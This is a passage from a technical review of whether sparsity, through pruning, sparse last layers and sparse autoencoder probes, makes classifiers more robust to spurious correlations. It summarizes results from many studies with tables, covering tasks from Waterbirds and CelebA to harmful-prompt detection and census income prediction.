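Emphasizing counterexamples raised the full network's accuracy by 30 points, while pruning added 7 to 12 points in each row. The pattern was similar on CelebA, where emphasizing counterexamples raised worst-group accuracy from 47.0 percent to 67.9 percent without pruning and 79.3 percent with it. Average accuracy fell from 97.8 percent to 95.9 and 94.5 percent, respectively.

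Park and colleagues suggest that pruning helps because a full network can memorize a few counterexamples, as Sagawa and colleagues found. Drawing a new random mask at every step makes memorization harder. Their table doesn't include networks pruned by an untargeted method and then fine-tuned with extra weight on counterexamples, so it can't show how much of the 7 to 12 points depends on choosing the right weights to prune.

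The method doesn't need labels for the spurious feature. It first trains a deliberately biased network and treats the examples that this network misclassifies as counterexamples. On Corrupted CIFAR10 with 1 percent counterexamples, 86 percent of the examples it selected were actually counterexamples, and the pruned network reached 41.6 percent accuracy. With a simpler selection method, only 20 percent were, and accuracy fell to 36.2 percent, still above the 28.0 percent from ordinary training.

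Park and colleagues also found that resetting the remaining weights to their initial values, as MRM does, limited the improvement, so they continued training from the existing values.

### A test with fixed weights

De Moura Matos and colleagues remove whole neurons or filters from a trained network and leave the other weights unchanged, so any improvement comes from the removal alone. When searching for which ones to remove, they give more weight to counterexamples and penalize information about the spurious feature in the network's last features. In a ten-class task where 1 percent of examples are counterexamples, each counterexample counts about 890 times as much as an example that follows the correlation.

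On digits with a colored background and 1 percent counterexamples, the full network had an accuracy of 88.9 percent on unbiased test data. The researchers varied the parts of the search:

| Extra weight on counterexamples | Penalty on color information | Accuracy (%) | Weights removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 91.9 | 5.8 |
| No | Yes | 91.1 | 18.7 |
| Yes | No | 96.0 | 18.5 |
| Yes | Yes | 96.1 | 20.9 |

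The methods in the two middle rows remove almost the same share of weights, but their accuracies differ by about 5 points. Neither method changes the remaining weights, so the difference comes from which neurons the search removed. This comparison is cleaner than the one with GraSP, though it is at a much lower sparsity.

The same experiment also tested two simpler pruning methods. Random pruning reduced accuracy quickly as sparsity increased. Magnitude pruning, which removes the filters with the smallest weights first, reduced it more slowly but did not beat the full network at any sparsity. A small weight is a poor sign that a filter is spurious, because training gives large weights to any feature that predicts the label well. De Moura Matos and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which pruned networks did worse on underrepresented classes and were more sensitive to distribution shifts,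 even when their overall accuracy hardly changed.

Even their targeted search can fail when counterexamples are rare. These are their results on Corrupted CIFAR10, with accuracy in percent on unbiased test data:

| Counterexamples in training | Full network | Pruned | Pruned and fine-tuned | Weights removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22.0 | 21.9 | 34.2 | 77.8 |
| 1% | 26.9 | 23.1 | 42.4 | 92.2 |
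| 2% | 33.4 | 42.8 | 50.5 | 89.6 |
| 5% | 47.2 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 82.3 |

With 2 or 5 percent counterexamples, pruning alone improved accuracy by 8 or 9 points. With 1 percent or fewer, it did not help, and the results at 1 percent had a standard deviation of 11 points between runs. In these cases, the full network may not contain a good subnetwork, or the search may have too few counterexamples to find one. Fine-tuning improved accuracy in every case, but it also gives counterexamples extra weight, so the improvement can't be attributed to pruning alone.

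Some of the method's best results depend on unbiased data. In CivilComments, the task is to recognize toxic comments, and the spurious feature is the mention of sensitive topics. The final mask raised accuracy on the worst group from 59.6 to 67.9 percent. Selecting the best mask with a validation set instead raised it to 80.4 percent. This difference of 12.5 points is larger than the 8.3-point gain from the final mask.

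The search also relies on labels for the spurious feature in the training data. On CelebA, De Moura Matos and colleagues replaced these labels with the predictions of a network trained for one pass through the data. The pruned network reached 87.5 percent, compared with 76.5 percent for the full network, although this average covers only the three best runs.

### Sparse weights and spurious features

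Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *SFP*, object that making a network's weights sparse does not necessarily make it use fewer spurious features, a point they credit to Zhang and colleagues. A uniform penalty on the weights can remove both invariant and spurious parts of the network. Their method, Spurious Feature-targeted Pruning, tries to penalize only the spurious parts.

During training, the method treats an example as dominated by spurious features if its loss is below a threshold, on the reasoning that the network learns the majority's spurious features first and so has a lower loss on examples that contain them. It then weakens the part of the network's representation that such examples use and removes the directions that become least important. In a linear approximation, Wang and colleagues find that the gap in loss between majority and minority grows with p_i² − p_o², where p_i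 and p_o are the two groups' shares of the training data. This equals p_i − p_o because the shares add up to 1. The difference is 0.9 when the minority makes up 5 percent of the data and zero when the groups are equal.

The method doesn't need test data, but low loss doesn't always indicate a spurious feature. In the mirrored example from earlier, one spurious feature matches every training label and 400 invariant features each match 70 percent of them. A classifier that gives the invariant features equal positive weight has its lowest loss on examples where most of those features match the label, so the rule would penalize the invariant features.

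Wang and colleagues report that their largest accuracy gains were 4.72 percent over other methods that change the network's structure and 23.35 percent over methods that don't. Typical gains were smaller. The 4.72 percent figure is more relevant for choosing between pruning methods. In the published version of their paper, they raise the same objection to sparsity limits that treat all training examples alike.

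*Winning Prize Comes from Losing Tickets* instead looks for weights that are sensitive to changes in the data distribution and leaves them out when learning invariant features. The paper reports that this improves several training methods, including ordinary training and IRM, on DomainBed, a collection of tests with data from different sources.

### Large learning rates

A network can also become easy to prune without anyone limiting its weights. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) finds that training with a large learning rate produces networks that rely less on spurious features and are easier to compress. The learning rate may cause both properties, so this result doesn't show that one causes the other.

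The paper's observations of single neurons suggest a mechanism. In a network trained on Colored MNIST with a learning rate of 0.1, a neuron's use of the spurious feature grew until a large update "reset" it. The paper tentatively attributes such updates to counterexamples the network misclassified.

Counterexamples can have this effect because the logistic loss has larger gradients on misclassified examples. If y times the score is 4 on an example that follows the correlation and −4 on a counterexample, the counterexample's gradient with respect to the score is about 55 times as large. This ratio is the same at every learning rate, but at a high rate a single update may be large enough to undo what a neuron has learned. The update could also leave a ReLU neuron with an output of zero on every input, and removing such a neuron changes nothing. The network would then become more robust and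 easier to compress, but the compressibility would not be the cause of the robustness.

A test of whether compression itself makes a network robust would change only the sparsity and keep the learning rate fixed. De Moura Matos and colleagues did this by using magnitude pruning to remove filters from a trained network, and the pruning never improved accuracy on unbiased data. However, this result comes from one small digit task, and they did not choose the network for being easy to compress.

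## Sparse linear classifiers on the features of trained networks

If researchers keep a trained network's earlier layers fixed and fit only a new last layer, the problem becomes linear. Whether a sparse last layer resists a distribution shift depends largely on the data used to choose its nonzero weights.

### Retraining the last layer on balanced data

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, started from networks that had trained on biased data in the ordinary way. They discarded the last layer and fitted a new one by logistic regression with an L1 penalty. For this step they used held-out images in which every combination of label and spurious feature was equally common. On Waterbirds, they had about 500 such images to set the weights of 2,048 features. The table shows accuracy in percent on the worst group:

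| Last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.9 | 46.9 |
| Refitted on balanced data, no L1 penalty | 87.7 | 86.0 |
| Refitted on balanced data, L1 penalty | 92.9 | 88.3 |

Most of the improvement came from the balanced data. The L1 penalty accounts for 5.2 of the 18 points gained on Waterbirds and 2.3 of the 41.4 points gained on CelebA. Even these gains may not be due to sparsity, because they were measured against training without the L1 penalty, and an L2 penalty might also have reduced overfitting.

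Balancing the data also makes it easier for an L1 penalty to remove the background feature. When land and water backgrounds are equally common for each kind of bird, the background no longer predicts the label and becomes an irrelevant feature. L1 penalties tend to discard such features, as Ng's theorem and the simulations of Zhu and colleagues showed. Kirichenko and colleagues say they used the penalty for the same reason, since they had far more features than images. When they had tens of thousands of ImageNet images, they used an L2 penalty instead.

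They chose the strength of the L1 penalty that gave the best worst-group accuracy on held-out data, so the group labels also influenced how sparse the layer was. They then averaged the weights from ten fits on different balanced subsets. A feature that only one of the ten fits uses still has a nonzero weight in the average, so the final layer can be much less sparse than any single fit.

Refitting the last layer works because the biased networks had already learned to recognize the birds. One network correctly classified 73.8 percent of the worst group on ordinary test pictures, but 93.7 percent when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain gray. A network trained only on gray backgrounds reached 95.5 percent. The score for a whole picture was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so a new last layer could reduce the background's contribution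 while keeping the bird's.

The networks learned useful features even when their training data contained no exceptions to the spurious correlation. A network trained on CelebA images with every blond man removed had a worst-group accuracy of 21.7 percent. Refitting its last layer on a balanced set that included blond men raised this to 89.0 percent.

This suggests that the failure in *Agree to Disagree*, where pruning could not recover a feature after training with a perfect spurious correlation, is not inevitable. Kirichenko and colleagues used similar two-part pictures, with an easy digit in the top half as the spurious feature. The biased network was always wrong on the worst group. When the bottom half was a harder digit, a new last layer still recovered it with 99 percent accuracy. A new last layer on a network trained only on the top halves reached 92 percent, which means that much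 of the accuracy comes from features useful for any digit. When the bottom half was a photograph of a car or truck, a new last layer did no better on the biased network than on one that had never seen such photographs, where it reached 61 percent, because no last-layer weights can make up for features the network never learned.

### Removing a known background

Knowing which part of a picture is spurious is not enough to remove its influence from the features. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) used an automatic tool to outline the bird in every Waterbirds training picture. They then measured how strongly each output of a ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet and not on Waterbirds, depended on the bird's pixels and on the background's. They used these measurements to choose the support of a linear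 classifier, keeping the outputs, or neurons, that depended most on the bird, and then fitted its weights on the biased training pictures without any penalty.

| Features available to the classifier | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All 2,048 neurons | 60.2 |
| 100 neurons that depend most on the bird | 67.7 |
| 300 most bird-related coordinates after a random rotation | 55.8 |
| First 20 principal components | 51.3 |
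| Learned encoding, label part | 78.7 |
| First 20 principal components of the label part | 81.7 |

Keeping only 100 neurons helped by 7.5 points, and selections of up to about 260 neurons also beat the full set. The background signal was therefore spread over many neurons, and even the most bird-related ones carried some of it. Randomly rotating the features removed the benefit, as expected from the earlier argument about rotation. The leading principal components did even worse because they usually contained the background.

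The last two rows use a linear transformation trained to divide the features into a part that predicts the bird, a part that predicts the background, and a remainder. Training used background labels and repeated pictures from the smaller groups until all groups were the same size. Each of the 20 directions in the last row can combine all 2,048 neurons, so the classifier is sparse in the new coordinates but dense in the original ones.

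Using fits on images with balanced backgrounds, Darbinyan and colleagues put the upper bound for an unpenalized classifier on the original features at 82.9 percent. Kirichenko and colleagues exceeded this with another linear classifier, which reached 88.7 percent using balanced data, an L1 penalty and ImageNet features with no further training of the network.

Keeping only the most bird-related neurons had opposite effects in the study's other two networks. In RegNetY, which has 7,392 features, it improved worst-group accuracy, and the improvement held with up to at least 1,000 neurons kept. In DINOv2, which was trained on unlabeled images, it reduced worst-group accuracy. DINOv2's neurons varied less in how much they depended on the bird, so most of them probably mixed bird and background. Limiting the number of neurons can't separate bird from background when each neuron mixes them, even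 if the person choosing the neurons knows exactly where the background is.

### Sparse last layers fitted to ordinary data

In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) fitted sparse last layers to make networks easier to inspect. They used ordinary training data, without balanced data or bird outlines. They fitted the layers with an elastic net, which combines L1 and L2 penalties, and picked the sparsest layer with validation accuracy within 5 percent of the best.

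Sparse linear classifiers lost little accuracy when they used only a few of a trained network's features. On ImageNet, a classifier that used 20 to 30 of the 2,048 features for each class reached 72.2 percent accuracy, compared with 74.0 percent for the dense layer. In classifying toxic comments, using fewer than ten features lowered accuracy from 83.3 to 82.5 percent.

The features carried much of the same information. In a dense layer that classified text as positive or negative, the five features with the largest weights gave 53.1 percent accuracy alone, while all the others together gave 91.3 percent. In the sparse layer, the top five gave 90.4 percent and the rest 50.9 percent. Sparsity made the prediction depend mostly on a few features, so it would also depend on any spurious signal those features carried.

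Some of the selected features were spurious. In the toxicity classifier, words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27 percent of the words that best activated the features for toxic comments. Wong and colleagues also inspected a version that other researchers had trained to remove this bias. In its sparse layer, identity words counted as evidence that a comment was harmless. Adding "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that this layer had classified correctly changed its prediction to "non-toxic" in 74.4 percent of cases. The standard dense layer classified 62.2 percent of the same altered comments as non-toxic.

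The results for ImageNet were similar. When the researchers edited a chain-link fence into a picture, the sparse layer predicted "ballplayer". Such edits consistently fooled the sparse layer and sometimes fooled the dense one. These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the sparse layers, because the researchers found the word and the fence by inspecting those layers. But the comparisons still show that a layer with only a few dozen features per class can depend on a spurious feature.

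Sparsity did make such features easier to find. Human annotators could describe what activated a feature in 20 percent more cases for the sparse layer, and of the patterns they identified, they judged a smaller share to be part of the surroundings. Setting one feature to zero corrected the prediction for over 30 percent of the sparse layer's mistakes on ImageNet. A person could use these findings to remove spurious features by hand, but this depends on the person's knowledge of the task as well as on sparsity.

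### Probes on sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder converts a network's activations into a much longer list of features, called latents, and then reconstructs the activations from them. Only a few latents are active on any one input. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one recognizable concept, which would give a sparse classifier better features to choose from than the network's own neurons.

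In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this with probes, mainly on Google's language model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they selected the sparse autoencoder latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes in the training data, then fitted a logistic regression on them with an L1 penalty. They compared this with a dense probe, a logistic regression on the original activations with an L2 penalty.

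Dense probes generally did better than sparse ones on eight tasks where the test data was shifted from the training data. Some test sets were in another language, some had names spelled differently or historical figures replaced with cartoon characters, and two contained harder examples of grammar and logic tasks.

One possible explanation is that the sparse probes had selected spurious latents. To test this, the researchers took three tasks with poor results and had one language model describe each of the top eight latents and another rank them by relevance. They then refitted the probes on only the most relevant latents. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised AUC on shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the shift had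 lowered it. Removing latents did not help on the third task.

Detecting the phrase "living room" posed a different problem. The best latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after translation into French. It responded most strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one. By its description, this latent is the most relevant feature available, and it predicts the training labels almost perfectly, but it is tied to English. As in the mirrored example, a dense probe may also use weaker features that remain predictive after the shift.

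The same study found clearly spurious features concentrated in single latents. In a task that involved distinguishing AI-written from human text, a latent that responded mainly to punctuation had an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a period. In three news-classification tasks, a single latent that apparently tracked text length had an AUC of about 0.99. A 1-sparse probe would readily select such a latent. A dense probe fitted to the AI-text task was also most active on punctuation, so neither approach avoided that shortcut.

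A single latent did have an advantage on one dataset with labeling errors. The dataset contained grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and a vote among three language models differed from a quarter of the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on the original labels and tested them on the disputed sentences, using the vote as the correct answer. A single latent that responded to ungrammatical text did best, followed by a probe on 128 latents and then the dense probe. The three were about equally accurate across all the sentences. When labels were flipped at random instead, sparse probes did no better than dense ones on average across all 113 tasks.

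### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried detecting whether a user's prompt has a harmful purpose, a task with more direct practical value. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some of the test prompts used new ways to disguise a harmful request or make a harmless one look suspicious. They expected sparse probes to transfer better because a dense probe can more easily pick up subtle spurious correlations.

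They found instead that probes on up to 50 latents were nearly perfect on data like the training set but did worse on the new data, where dense probes remained nearly perfect. With five or more latents, the gap was small. The results were similar whether the researchers used the training data to choose latents by the difference in class averages or by an L1 penalty. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations helped, but not enough to match the dense probe. The team cited this result and parallel work when it gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

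Before comparing the methods, Smith and colleagues removed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as endings in brackets, which they had found using the sparse probes. They note that this slightly favored the dense probes, which might otherwise have relied on the formatting. The experiment therefore tests transfer without the most obvious shortcuts, and it is unknown what spurious signal remained in the training prompts.

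Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, replied that the result is evidence less about sparse autoencoders than about the value of sparsity itself. He argued that a probe using only a few latents might not generalize better even if the latents were perfect, and he found the conceptual arguments that it would somewhat weak. The mirrored example supports his caution, because a sparse classifier fails there even though no feature mixes the invariant and spurious signals.

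Marks thought that a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a classifier may use. He and his colleagues had done this in earlier work on biographies, where gender was the spurious feature, by removing the latents related to gender without needing examples labeled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, which he acknowledged made the result less impressive. Both methods rely on a person who already knows what is spurious.

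### Better dictionaries

Poorly learned latents could also explain the failures. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied artificial data in which they knew the true concepts. Each concept has a direction in activation space, and the list of these directions is called a dictionary. Their test data combined concepts that never occurred together in training.

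A method that solves a new optimization problem for each input recovered the concepts almost perfectly when it was given the true dictionary, even for the new combinations. It still failed with the dictionary that a sparse autoencoder had learned, because many of the learned directions were badly wrong. The main problem was therefore the learned dictionary, not the autoencoder's quick way of computing its latents.

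The paper also explains how dense probes can fail. A network may represent more concepts than it has dimensions, in which case their directions have to overlap. For example, suppose three concepts share two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart. A probe along the first direction gives a score of 1 when only the first concept is present, at strength 1. If the second concept is also present, at strength 2, the score falls to 0, the same as when no concept is present. If strengths can't be negative, a sparse method that knows the three directions can still recover both concepts.

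This matters when there are many concepts. For a million concepts with 100 active at a time, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that nonlinear methods need about 920 dimensions and linear probes about 20,000. Many language models have around 4,000 dimensions. These estimates ignore constant factors. The dense probes for harmful requests also worked well in practice, so some concepts are evidently easier to read linearly than the general estimate suggests.

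Even a perfect dictionary doesn't determine which concept a classifier will use. Suppose every training example contains either the first and second concepts or the second and third. If the label is whether the first concept is present, the absence of the third also predicts it perfectly. A 1-sparse classifier can therefore fit the training data equally well with either concept, but if it uses the third, it will misclassify every example that combines the first and third.

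On the language model Gemma-2-2B, the per-input method with a learned dictionary beat standard sparse autoencoders on all eight datasets. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, it also beat probes on the original activations. Better dictionaries could therefore improve sparse probes, but learning them at scale remains an open problem.

The results are more favorable for images. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that linear classifiers had higher out-of-distribution accuracy on sparse autoencoder features than on the original features. The paper suggests that training the autoencoder on ImageNet first made the classes easier to fit. But sparsity here means that few features are active at a time, so the gain is not evidence that limiting the number of classifier weights helps.

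### Income prediction in a new state

Aaronson and colleagues varied the number of nonzero weights over a wide range, though on raw census data and not on the features of a network. They predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, training on about 65,000 Californians and testing on 58,797 Texans. The data had 711 columns after they gave each category its own column, and only 287 of those came from the variables normally used for this task. They fitted logistic regression at 17 strengths of the L1 penalty, and the table shows some of the results. Accuracy is the average over the two income classes, in percent:

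| Nonzero weights | California (held-out) | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5 | 81.7 |
| 42 | 86.3 | 85.4 |
| 102 | 87.5 | 86.8 |
| 449 | 87.7 | 86.2 |
| 604 | 87.7 | 85.4 |
| 672 | 87.7 | 82.9 |
| 702 | 87.6 | 77.3 |

Accuracy in Texas was highest with about 102 nonzero weights and fell by more than nine points as the classifier became dense, while accuracy in California hardly changed. The researchers link the decline to columns whose distributions differ more between the states. The classifier starts using these columns at around 100 nonzero weights. The harmful signal was probably spread over many columns, since no small group of them stands out in the results.

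The L1 penalty selected the columns using only Californian data, but finding the best number of columns required the Texan results. Choosing that number on held-out Californian data would have given about 449 nonzero weights and a score in Texas only 0.6 points below the best. A very tight limit was harmful, since the classifier with eight nonzero weights did worse in Texas than the one with 604.

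The number of nonzero weights doesn't fully explain the decline. Going from 102 to 604 nonzero weights reduced accuracy in Texas by 1.4 points, while going from 672 to 702 reduced it by 5.6 points. In the second step, the researchers made the penalty 200 times weaker, which also lets the existing weights grow. Larger weights may therefore have reduced accuracy more than additional ones did, and an L2 penalty might have prevented much of that loss.

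How the researchers matched the two states' data may also have contributed. A category that occurs only in California becomes a column of zeros in Texas, so its weight has no effect on a Texan's score. If a dense classifier relied on many such columns to balance its other weights, its scores in Texas would be distorted even if the relation between income and the remaining columns were the same in both states.
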